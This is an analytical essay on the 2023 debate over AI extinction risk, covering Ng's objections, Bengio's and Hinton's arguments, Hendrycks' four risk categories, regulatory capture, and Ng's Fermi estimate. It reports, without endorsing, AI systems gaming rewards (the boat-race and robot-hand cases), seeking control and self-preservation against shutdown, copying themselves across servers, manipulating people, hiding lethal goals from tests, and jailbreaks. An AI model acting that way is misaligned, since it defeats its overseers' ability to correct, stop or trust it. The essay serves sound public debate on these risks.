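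Bengio agreed that a large and varied set of safe AI systems should help against a rogue one, but nobody knew how to build superhuman systems that defenders could trust. He was most concerned that somebody would find a better algorithm, run it with the computing power and data already available, and suddenly have a system far more intelligent than any other. The defenders' numbers and money would then be of little help. Attackers may also have the easier job, as the reader on the forum suggested. A terrorist has to release one virus, while the defenders have to detect it and protect billions of people.

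Bengio gave a similar answer to people who, like Ng in April, expected to be able to switch off a dangerous system. He borrowed a list of difficulties from Oliver Sourbut's overview of the problem. The system may gain power too fast or too quietly for anyone to react, it may have copied itself elsewhere, and some people may depend on its services so heavily that they resist shutting it down.

Whether the defenders would win depends on whether AI improves gradually or suddenly, and on whether safe systems keep up with unsafe ones. In 2023 both sides were guessing at the answers. Still, Bengio's wording of D covers only existing defenses and omits the ones that people would build with better AI.

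### Control as a means to other goals

Hinton had an answer to LeCun's point that AI lacks a drive to dominate. He agreed that AI has no built-in motives like people's, such as finding food and staying alive. But Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reporting from a conference in May 2023, described his worry that somebody would sooner or later enable AI systems to create subgoals, which are steps toward another goal. Hinton thought such a system would quickly find that control is a useful subgoal, because more control helps with nearly any task.

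Researchers call this an instrumental goal, and Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) used this example and also cited an OpenAI experiment that trained software agents to play hide and seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for evading the seekers, but the hiders learned to build shelters out of objects lying around.

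The experiment supports the first half of Hinton's argument, since the agents discovered a useful intermediate step that nobody had rewarded. It provides little evidence about whether a system would resist its developers, because building a shelter in a game does not put the agents in conflict with theirs.

Hinton also suggested that a system might gain control by learning manipulation from Machiavelli and every novel ever written, then getting people to act on its behalf. He pointed out that someone good at manipulating others can invade a building in Washington without going there. AI might then keep humans around for a while to run the power stations, he said, but "after that, maybe not."

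Those last four words were all he said there about how humanity might end. He had argued for the motive and named a means, but he assumed that the manipulation would work on enough people and that a system in control would eventually have no use for us.

Bengio made a similar argument in Toronto, where he said that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. Fortune (2025) reported in October that he was still warning about machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

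### Four categories of catastrophe

Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tried to fill in what the Center's statement had left out. They wrote that the public had little accessible information on how an AI catastrophe might happen, so they sorted the possible causes into four categories and illustrated them with made-up short stories.

Their category of malicious use includes the bioweapon route that Ng mentioned. In their story, a company's bioengineering model leaks onto the internet, and an extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a deadly virus uses the model to design one. The virus spreads silently for months and kills millions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues explained that they had kept the story somewhat vague to avoid inspiring anyone. Some of the vagueness that Ng found frustrating may therefore have been deliberate and sensible. But readers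 cannot judge a plan without its details, and the deaths in the story fall well short of extinction.

An AI race is a competition that pushes people to deploy unsafe systems. In one story about such a race, armies let AI systems make more and more decisions because human officers react too slowly. A system then wrongly detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before the officers understand how it began. In 2010, stock trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way, and a trillion dollars of value vanished within minutes, although the market soon recovered.

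Hendrycks and colleagues also explained why a sensible leader might go along with this. A leader who expects a 99% chance of losing a war without the new weapons may accept a 10% chance of human extinction with them. They thought a failure to stop such races was the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

Organizational risks are accidents and bad decisions inside the companies that build AI. In the story, a company's chief risk officer warns that its models could help hackers. The other executives keep overruling the officer, who resigns. Terrorists then use the company's next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

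The fourth category is rogue AI. Hendrycks and colleagues described its mechanisms as more speculative than the rest, but cited experiments. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly instead of racing. It scored more points than it could have by following the course, even though it kept crashing into other boats and set its own boat on fire. Other researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball.

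They condensed the worry into three premises, which they called plausible but not certain. The first is that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. The second is that perfectly controllable agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controllable ones that people still want to use. The third is that some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans. They concluded that if the premises are true, AI could take power away from humanity. People could still be alive after losing that power.

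Bengio, Hinton and others left a similar gap in their consensus paper, which came out in the same month as Ng's letter. They described how autonomous systems might win people's trust, acquire money and copy themselves across servers to avoid shutdown, and they mentioned biological weapons. They named extinction as a possible result without explaining how such weapons would reach everybody.

### The species analogy

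Ng's example of inadvertent extinction comes from an analogy that many of these researchers used. Bengio wrote that smarter species have wiped out less smart ones, including other hominids and more than 900 species in the past 500 years. He took the example of gorillas from Russell, who said people are driving them to extinction in pursuit of other things, such as profit, not because they want gorillas dead. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who argued on Bengio's side in Toronto, told The Hub about species that died out because people chopped down the rainforest for money. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a harmful AI to someone who removes an ant colony from the front lawn.

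Ng described the cause as a lack of awareness, which makes the argument sound sillier than it is, because it is hard to believe that a superintelligence would kill eight billion people without noticing. In most versions the problem is indifference, as with the loggers, who may know that animals live in the forest but cut it down anyway. Ng probably did not invent his version, though. Bengio told The Hub that a badly specified goal could lead to actions that "maybe the AI doesn't realize" are bad for us.

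*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, attacked the analogy. Three of the four writers belong to Mila, Bengio's institute. They wrote that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its climate or habitat. AI does not compete with us for resources, they argued, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It cannot physically hunt us, although it could kill large numbers of people if somebody gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. And people decide how much AI affects the climate.

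They considered extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely, but conceded that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill us if it no longer needed us because machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making and power-plant maintenance by themselves. Such an economy would take a long time to build, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. Hinton's remark about the power stations also depends on machines doing all this work without people.

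Richards and colleagues were less convincing on other points. To show that intelligence does not decide which species survives, they cited the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species. But plants have no intentions, so this is also a good example of inadvertent extinction.

An AI system also doesn't need robots if it can persuade people to build things for it. The essay answered this objection by calling for AI literacy and for tools against manipulation, like those against phishing emails. These might not help much against the kind of persuader Hinton had in mind. And AI's dependence on people would not deter a terrorist who is happy to see the power stations fail too.

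The analogy is also weak because many of the species people have wiped out lived in small numbers or small areas, and none could understand what was happening and organize against it. Humans live on every continent and can do both. A species losing its forest to a more powerful one is therefore a better model for humans losing power than for human extinction.

### From losing control to losing everyone

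Ng's criticism was right about the last step, from mass death to extinction. Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A virus would have to reach remote islands, crews at sea and people who had shut themselves in with a year's supply of food, and a war would have to spread to countries that nobody had a reason to attack. An explanation of extinction has to cover how the last few thousand survivors would die, and the arguments made in 2023 rarely did.

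But Ng called the arguments as a whole vague, and the parts about losing control are not vague. Researchers had shown in experiments that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, and the claim that gaining control helps a system achieve most goals is precise enough to be disproved if it were false. If Ng still thought that AGI was too far off to matter, or that defenders would have better AI than attackers, he could have said so in the letter. Either objection would have addressed the arguments. Instead, he summarized two routes in a sentence and complained that they lacked detail.

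Bengio also defended the lack of detail by arguing that nobody can reliably predict the behavior of entities much smarter than we are. People often illustrate this point with chess. You can be confident that a grandmaster will beat you, but you can't say which moves they will use, because if you could foresee those moves, you would play as well as a grandmaster. On this view, nobody can give the exact route to extinction, whether or not the danger is real.

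The chess analogy explains why nobody can describe the route, but it isn't evidence that a route exists. We expect the grandmaster to win because we have seen thousands of games between strong and weak players, and nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superhuman AI. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may also lose to a decent amateur, and AI would start without hands, power stations or chip factories. Finally, a chess player wins only by trapping the king, whereas an AI system could achieve all its goals and leave people alive.

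The chess argument is also of little use for bioweapons in the near term, when the attacker is a human with a better assistant. Researchers can test whether such an assistant makes a difference, which is a question about ordinary biology and terrorists.

### Proving a negative

Ng was also right that he could not prove AI will never cause extinction. But the signatories had asked the world to reduce the risk, not to prove there was none. People routinely take precautions against things that will probably never happen to them, such as house fires.

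Ng's comparison with aliens works only if the two dangers are about equally remote, and he gave no argument for that. We dismiss the danger from aliens because nobody has detected any and hardly anyone is trying to bring them here. By contrast, companies were spending billions of dollars to make AI more capable, as Bengio pointed out.

Bengio also distinguished unlikely scenarios from uncertain ones. He thought that if a scenario seems broadly plausible but nobody knows the details, people should try to work them out instead of dismissing the scenario. Ng treated the missing details as a reason to dismiss it. That is sometimes reasonable, because a false theory is often vague at exactly the point where it would fail. But people who look at a real danger very early will also lack details.

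The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Hendrycks and colleagues thought developers should have to show that a system is safe before training it. They borrowed the risk analyst Nassim Taleb's line that nobody needs evidence of a loaded gun to turn down Russian roulette. Ng put the burden on the people who feared extinction. But by October he was calling the fears overblown and urging his readers to promote a positive view of AI, so by Askell's test he had to give the public an argument too.

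Bengio also took the uncertain danger seriously because of its size, since even a small chance of extinction may deserve attention. Richards and colleagues compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Once somebody treats the harm as infinite, any story about the end of the world deserves unlimited attention, however unlikely it is. Bengio still considered the probability of extinction, relying on experts who thought it was far from negligible.

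Richards and colleagues did not want research on extinction to stop, but they objected to making it a global priority. They noted that humanity spends relatively little on protection from asteroids, although a large one could wipe us out and large ones have hit Earth before. But people can be relaxed about asteroids because astronomers have tracked most of the biggest ones near Earth and can estimate how often one hits, whereas nobody had a similar estimate for AI in 2023.

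## October 2023: the charge that large companies stoke fear, and the replies

On 30 October 2023, the Australian Financial Review published an interview in which Ng accused large technology companies of stoking the fear of extinction to hold back their competitors. He told the reporter, John Davidson, that some of these companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." By open source, Ng means AI models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, such as Meta's Llama 2, released that July. According to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he added that the fear had been "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community.

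In October, Ng said that tech companies were spreading the fear, and he gave their reason for doing so. In June he had said only that it was convenient for them.

### The word "lying"

Many readers saw a stronger accusation. Business Insider's headline on the interview had Ng saying that Big Tech companies are "lying" about the risk of AI wiping out humanity. Recruiting News Network's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023) reposted that version the same day. The copy on Business Insider's Indian site has a milder headline, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), but the accusation of lying is still in the first bullet point under it.

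The remarks that these outlets quote from Ng do not include the word "lying," but VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* put it in quotation marks when describing what he had said. LeCun responded that at least one Big Tech company, meaning his employer, Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk," and added that lying was "a big word that I haven't used." He thought some tech leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and that they had a superiority complex.

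Ng's words were harsh, since the "so" in his sentence makes the wish to avoid competition the cause of the fear. But a company can create a lot of fear without lying, by repeating something its executives believe. Ng declined to guess what the executives believed. He had taught Sam Altman at Stanford and taken him on as an intern, but when Altman came up, Ng said, "I can't read his mind" (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

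SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quoted Ng as calling licensing requirements for AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that combines two bad ones: that AI could end humanity, and that governments should impose burdensome licensing. He said he supported thoughtful regulation but thought no regulation would be better than what governments were proposing.

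A person can accept one of the two ideas without the other. The investor Elad Gil did so in a blog post that Fortune (2023) quoted in September. He believed that AI was an existential risk over the coming decades, but he opposed regulating it for now, partly because he thought rules would favor the big companies.

### Who gains from fear

In his Halloween letter in The Batch, Ng listed others with a financial reason to spread fear. Individuals can get attention, which may lead to speaking fees. Nonprofits can raise money to fight "phantoms that they've conjured." Legislators can attract campaign contributions by acting tough on tech companies. He mentioned large companies separately, writing that some of their lobbyists were trying to convince policymakers that large AI models should need government licenses.

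In December, Ng gave US senators a similar list in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). This time he put large companies first and left out legislators.

A reader could use this list of motives to dismiss almost any warning, since a well-known scientist may want attention, a charity may want donations, and a company may want to shut out its rivals. Ng did not go that far, and granted that many of the worried people were sincere.

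### Licensing, an executive order and a summit

At a US Senate hearing in May, many of the speakers, including Altman, had proposed a licensing system for powerful AI. Ng feared that licenses would protect large companies from competitors. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of tech companies, also suspected that licensing would suit the industry, but for a different reason. In The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she said it might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies would point to their licenses and face no real liability when their systems went wrong.

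President Biden issued an executive order on AI on the day of the interview. Akin Gump's *Akin Intelligence November 2023* (2023) describes the order's reporting requirements for "dual use foundation models," general-purpose models powerful enough to pose serious security risks. Developers would have to send the government the results of their red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies that rent out enough computing power for very large training runs would also have to verify their customers' identities.

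Ala Shaabana, a co-founder of the Opentensor Foundation, which develops open AI technology, told LinuxInsider that developers would now need government approval for their models. That would have amounted to licensing, but the lawyers' summaries describe only a duty to report.

Two days later, the British government opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke in London beforehand and compared the fear of AI to earlier moral panics about radio, the bicycle and video games. He complained of a "Dutch auction" in which people tried to outdo each other with outlandish theories of how AI would go wrong. Ng was accusing large tech companies of creating fear, but Clegg, an executive at one of the largest, was trying to calm it.

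### How fear could become a barrier to competitors

Economists call it regulatory capture when rules come to serve the firms they govern, for instance by shutting out competitors. On a panel on 15 November, Ng described how this might happen with AI. The transcript is the World Economic Forum's *State of Generative AI* (2023).

People who fear extinction ask for a different type of rule than people who worry about biased loans or unsafe medical devices. Governments can address those harms by regulating lenders and device makers, which Ng wanted them to do. But if the worry is that a model itself might escape or help to design a virus, governments have to act before anyone turns the model into a product. They might then require everyone who trains a large model to get a license or file detailed reports.

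Complying with regulation takes lawyers, testers and paperwork, and much of this work is the same whether a developer has ten customers or a billion. Suppose it costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend 50% and probably close.

The large company might even gain from the rule. If the startup would otherwise have taken 1% of the large company's sales, the company protects $100 million of revenue by spending $5 million. Aswin Prabhakar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told LinuxInsider that this kind of difference in resources "creates a moat around the established players." Ng compared it to companies climbing a ladder and pulling it up behind them.

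Open-source developers would have a harder time than other small firms. Many give their models away, so they have little or no revenue to pay for compliance. They also cannot meet some requirements a regulator might set. Sara Hooker, who ran a research lab at the AI company Cohere, pointed out on the same panel that a released model is a file anyone can copy, so its developer can no longer track who is using it. If a license required developers to monitor their models, or made them responsible for what strangers did with them, even a rich company could not safely release an open one.

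At least one person at a large company seems to have seen open source as a threat. In a memo leaked in May 2023, someone who was apparently a Google researcher argued that open-source models were "quietly eating our lunch." The researcher thought they were faster, more customizable and, for their size, more capable than Google's and OpenAI's models.

### Exempting small developers

This mechanism works only if small developers have to pay the cost, and governments can exempt them. The executive order's reporting rules applied only above certain thresholds. According to Dentons Global Advisors' *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI* (2023), only a handful of large US companies were developing systems powerful enough to be covered. The startup in the example would have paid nothing, and the burden would have fallen on the companies that Ng suspected of wanting it.

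The exemption might not last. The government could change the thresholds, and a startup that wants to compete with the leaders eventually has to train models as large as theirs. A group of academics, investors and startup founders wrote to Biden on 3 November to say the order might stifle innovation, according to *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024). The AI policy researchers Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani were calmer. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they called the order "good news on paper" for open models, but warned that much would depend on the details.

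To spare small firms, Ng suggested in his written statement to the Senate that rules should be stricter for applications that reach more people. A company with 100 million users would have to be much more transparent than a project with 100, and companies with that many users can usually afford the paperwork. This is sensible for misinformation, because a false story does more harm when more people see it. But it would do little about the danger that the supporters of licensing had in mind, since a system that escapes from a laboratory or helps one terrorist can be dangerous when it has few or no users.

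### What the charge predicts

If Ng was right, we would expect large firms to lobby for licensing and similar requirements, and those requirements to burden new companies more than established ones. We would also expect the fear to come mainly from people who stand to gain from it.

The evidence on lobbying was mixed in 2023, and lobbying in the following years is a better test. Altman did ask for licensing, but Stuart Russell made almost the opposite complaint in September. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports his argument that the tech sector had held up regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens." Meta was publicly playing down the danger. On the November panel, Pilar Manchón, a senior director at Google, agreed with Ng that governments should regulate applications and not the technology itself,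 and Peter Hallinan of Amazon Web Services argued that open-source models help make AI safer.

A company's lobbyists may say different things in private than its employees say on a panel. Even so, large tech companies do not all have the same interests. Meta gives its models away, and Amazon can rent computers to people who run open models as easily as to people who run closed ones. The companies with the most to gain from limits on open source are those that make their money by selling access to their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, both were much smaller than Google, Amazon or Meta.

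Ng also said on the panel that many US officials rolled their eyes when extinction came up, but that a faction in the government would welcome slower open-source development because foreign adversaries might use the models. If so, open source could face restrictions even without corporate lobbying or any fear of extinction in government.

The prediction about who bears the cost had better support, because fixed costs weigh more on small firms unless a rule exempts them. Ng later told Global Venturing that somebody at a very large American company had privately welcomed Europe's AI law because "we could be the only ones with resources to comply." This secondhand remark from an unnamed person shows that a company was pleased with a rule, not that it had created the fear behind it.

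### Hinton, and LeCun's answer to him

Hinton replied to Ng on X within about a day. He wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction "a big-tech conspiracy," and that this theory did not fit with Hinton's own departure from Google, which he left so that he could speak freely about the threat.

Hinton had given the same reason when he resigned from Google in May, according to Hemmadi's *Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns AI becoming increasingly dangerous* (2023). He had worked there part-time for a decade, CNN reported in *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*.

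Hinton's reply works well against the claim that everyone who fears extinction is protecting a business, because before speaking out he gave up a job at one of the companies that ought to profit from the fear. But Ng had accused only some large companies, and they might be exaggerating for profit even if Hinton is completely honest.

LeCun made this point to Hinton directly. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him as telling Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. This version of the charge is more plausible than Ng's because it does not require companies to have invented anything, only to use fears that scientists sincerely hold.

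The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists." Both groups supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were closed. Andreessen had applied the idea to AI in the essay that Ng recommended to his readers in June. The idea explains how a bad law might pass, but the bootleggers' profits are not evidence for or against the Baptists' view of alcohol.

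Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, also sided with Ng against the big companies. She called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" without scientific support, and said Big Tech was using it to promote its products and strengthen its position. She is a longtime critic of large tech companies, so her support is harder to attribute to commercial interest than that of LeCun, whose employer was releasing open models.

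Ng does not seem to have answered Hinton's post publicly. In the same few days, according to VentureBeat, he posted a photo of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

### Hassabis, Musk and Bengio

LeCun had made a similar charge the day before Ng's interview appeared. Ng named no companies, but LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "massive corporate lobbying." He warned that if their campaigns succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe in itself.

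Hassabis denied this on 31 October, in a CNBC interview that appears in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He was answering LeCun, who had made much the same accusation as Ng. Hassabis said Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had written. He was worried about near-term harms such as deepfakes, about people misusing AI, and about whether developers could control AGI, and he wanted to discuss rules well before the danger arrived.

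Hassabis's denial is weak evidence, since he would presumably have denied the charge whether or not it was true. He called misuse a question of how widely AI systems spread and who has access to them. People who sincerely worry about misuse often want to limit access to powerful models, but so do people who sell access to a closed one. Outsiders therefore cannot infer an executive's motive from the policy he supports.

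Musk replied that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars," not from a startup in a garage. This was a fair answer to the worry about small firms, because a rule that applied only to such clusters would not affect them. His reply is also consistent with the executive order's thresholds. However, Musk is not a reliable source on motives, because he had founded his own AI company, xAI, that year.

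Bengio also published an opinion piece in Canada's Globe and Mail in late October, though he did not reply to Ng directly. He wrote that the major risks of AI were keeping him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson. He was not an obvious ally of large companies either, having criticized their race to sell AI in May (Bove, 2023, *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech’s arms race threatens*).

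A week before Ng's interview, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had also proposed in their consensus paper that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Unlike the $5 million in the example, this amount grows with the budget. A company that spends $3 billion on AI research would spend $1 billion of it on safety, and a startup that spends $3 million would spend $1 million. The proposal counts against the charge that Bengio and Hinton were trying to help Google keep out smaller competitors.

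### What a motive can show

Ng's charge may be partly true, but a motive to exaggerate a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not he believed in it, his warning is not evidence either way. Anyone persuaded by Ng should therefore ignore Altman's signature on the extinction statement and consider the arguments and the views of people with less to gain.

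Self-interest does not easily explain some of these people's warnings. Hinton had left the industry, and Bengio and Russell were professors who criticized the companies they were supposedly helping. They could still be mistaken, and they do get attention for their warnings, as Ng's list suggests. But all three were already famous in their field, and academics can get plenty of invitations without putting their reputations behind the claim, as Hinton and Bengio did, that the technology they had spent their careers on might be a disaster.

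The charge is also wrong to say that the companies were "creating" the fear. Ng had been answering questions about killer robots since 2015, before ChatGPT existed or any company had to compete with an open-source version of it, and Yudkowsky had started warning people long before that. At most, the companies helped spread the fear and made it respectable in Washington, which would still matter for policy.

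Ng's concession about sincerity also limits what the charge can prove. If many of the people worried about AI are sincere, their motives don't show whether they are right, and someone still has to answer their arguments.

Ng's charge is more useful as a warning about legislation. Politicians who fear extinction may pass rules that do little to prevent it but strongly protect the companies that helped write them. He said on the November panel that his biggest surprise of 2023 was how much time he had spent trying to convince governments not to outlaw open-source software. A legislator who believes in the danger has just as much reason as a skeptic to check whom a licensing rule would burden and whether it would make anyone safer.

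Critics can make the same argument about Ng. His AI Fund, which started in 2018 with $175 million (Fortune, 2018), backs startups that benefit from light regulation and from free models they can build on.

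## December 2023: Ng's one-in-ten-million estimate before the US Senate

In his Halloween letter, Ng dealt with the arguments for extinction in a few sentences. Five weeks later, he told US senators that one scenario, in which an AI system takes over and kills everyone within a century, had about a one-in-ten-million chance of happening.

Ng gave the estimate in his written statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of nine private meetings at which senators heard from outsiders before drafting laws on AI. The eighth meeting, on 6 December 2023, was about doomsday scenarios, and Ng and Bengio were among the 17 participants. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began by giving each participant thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)," the probability that AI will turn out disastrously for humanity. *What to know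 about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (Axios, 2023) quotes one participant who called this "kind of surreal" and said the answers varied widely, when people answered at all.

Ng repeated much of his letter in the statement, including the aliens and the discouraged students. He said he had talked to many of the leading people who worry about catastrophe, but he still wrote, "I don't see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction." This time he also explained why he thought intelligent people overestimate the danger and showed how they might estimate it better.

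### Regulating blenders instead of motors

Ng wanted governments to regulate the applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender or an electric car. It is hard to say what could go wrong with a motor without knowing its use, but once engineers have built an electric car, regulators can write rules for cars. Ng wanted them to treat medical and lending software the same way.

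Ng objected to rules that judge a model by how much computation went into developing it, as Biden's executive order did. He compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But either could run the machinery in a laboratory that makes a bioweapon, so he thought governments should regulate weapons and biological products rather than motors.

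This works well for loans and medical devices but less well for the danger that the senators had met to discuss, because a bigger motor only turns things with more force, while a bigger model can do things that a smaller one cannot do at all. Bengio (2023) pointed out in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten, and that similar but larger systems could write software four years later. Ng himself had told Harris in 2015 that progress came largely from more computing power and data. Bengio wanted regulators to use computation as a rough proxy for danger, since people often don't know what an advanced system will be like before they build it.

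A motor also does nothing until somebody installs it, whereas an AI system that acts on its own might do harm while its developer is still testing it.

Ng's broader comparison of AI to electricity was also unlucky, because Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, asked everyone to avoid the usual metaphors. He said AI was neither as innocuous as electricity nor, in most of its uses, as dangerous as nuclear power. Ng couldn't have known this when he wrote his statement, because participants had to submit theirs beforehand.

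### Kahneman's tsunami

Ng explained the experts' fear by citing Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on how people make judgments. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman wrote that if you ask people how likely a tsunami is to hit California, they will picture tsunamis and tend to guess too high. Ng added that people generally overweight very small probabilities, and will probably give too high a number for a catastrophe that has a 0.0001% chance of happening. He therefore wasn't surprised that many people, including some AI scientists, overestimated the risk from AI, and he thought averaging their opinions was a poor way to measure it.

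The psychology is sound, but Ng had to assume that the risk is tiny to apply it. We can't tell from people's tendency to overestimate a 0.0001% risk whether the risk from AI is 0.0001% or 10%. In the same book, Kahneman also described the opposite error, in which people often neglect rare disasters that they have neither experienced nor been reminded of. Someone who has seen a lot of films about killer robots might well overestimate the risk from AI, but an engineer whose software has never hurt anyone might neglect it.

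### Three steps to extinction

Instead of averaging opinions, Ng recommended a Fermi estimate, a rough figure that you get by splitting a question into steps and multiplying a guess for each. The method takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi. Ng's example had three steps, all within the next 100 years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, deliberately or by accident. For example, somebody asks it to reduce carbon emissions, and it decides that the best way is to get rid of people. Ng put this at less than 0.1%, because the advanced systems of 2023 already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.
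2. Other leading AI systems do not identify the rogue one and raise the alarm or stop it. Ng put this at less than 1%, because companies, universities and others were getting better at identifying AI risks.
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps through access to nuclear weapons or by manipulating people into using them. Ng put this at less than 1% too. He thought that killing every human would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable, and that safeguards around nuclear weapons would make this very hard.

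The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million. Ng pointed out that at that rate, we would expect AI to cause extinction in this way about once in a billion years.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated various existential risks over the next century. He put the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million, ten times higher than Ng's figure for an AI takeover. He put the risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, though this includes outcomes that people survive. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord meant his numbers to show only the right order of magnitude, but his AI estimate is still a million times higher than Ng's.

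Ng called his calculation hypothetical. He wrote that it illustrated a method and did not give a definitive answer, and that some of his assumptions were debatable, such as that the AI that wipes out humanity would be among the top systems. He thought a more rigorous study of the steps would produce a better estimate. But he also said he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless, so the number roughly reflects his opinion.

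Others have repeated the number without the caveat. A collection of quotations on AI from the Improve the News Foundation lists Ng as giving a "1/10,000,000 chance" of AI causing human extinction, but his estimate covered only a takeover by a rogue system. He discussed bioweapons separately in the same statement and gave no number for them.

Still, the estimate was a big improvement on his letter, to which his opponents in October could only reply that their arguments were not vague. With the estimate, they could say which of his three numbers they thought was wrong. Bengio had invited the same kind of reply in June, when he asked skeptics which of his four statements they thought was wrong.

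### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each number is the probability of that step *given* that the earlier ones have already happened:

P(extinction) = P(rogue) × P(not stopped | rogue) × P(able to kill everyone | rogue and not stopped)

The vertical bar means "given," so the second number is the chance that other systems miss a system that has gone rogue. This may be much higher than the chance that they miss an ordinary fault.

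Engineers know this problem from nuclear power. A single cause can disable several backup generators at once, as in 2011, when a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. If each generator fails 1% of the time, multiplying their separate probabilities makes it seem almost impossible for all of them to fail together, which greatly understates the risk.

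With AI, the common cause could be the rogue system's own abilities. A system that passes its developer's tests while hiding a lethal goal is probably good at hiding things, so other systems are less likely to catch it. It may also be unusually good at manipulating people, which is one way Ng thought it might get nuclear weapons used. If companies train their systems by similar methods on similar data, the systems meant to raise the alarm may have the same flaw.

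If a system able to go rogue unseen had a 30% chance of succeeding at each of the two later steps, the product would be 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000. This is 900 times Ng's figure, even with his first number unchanged.

The 30% is as much a guess as Ng's 1%, and the steps could also depend on each other in a way that lowers the risk. For example, a system that tries to reduce carbon emissions by killing everybody has badly misunderstood its instructions, so it might also be bad at hiding its plans. But Ng's opponents mostly worry about a system that understands what people want and pursues something else.

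### One system or a thousand

Ng's first step is that "one of" the world's top systems goes rogue. His 0.1% is most naturally read as the chance that at least one of them does so during the century. But his reason for the number was about how an individual system behaves, so it can easily be read as the chance for each system.

This makes a big difference. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that companies build ten top systems a year, or 1,000 in a century, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of going rogue. The chance that at least one of them does is

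1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The probability of the first step rises from 0.1% to 63%. If each rogue system then has Ng's 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through the other two steps, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. If it instead has a 30% chance at each of those steps, the total risk is almost 9%.

On the natural reading, Ng was at least 99.9% sure that no top system would adopt such a goal in the next hundred years, including the systems of 2100, which nobody can describe. His evidence was the good behavior of systems in 2023. He cited Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI was already very good at avoiding accidental harms, but that argument did not cover harms directed by expert adversaries, who could supply the lethal goal. Bengio told the senators that researchers had found a sequence of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question without constraints, and that removing the safety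 protections from Meta's Llama 2 cost only a few hundred dollars.

### Routes that are missing from the list

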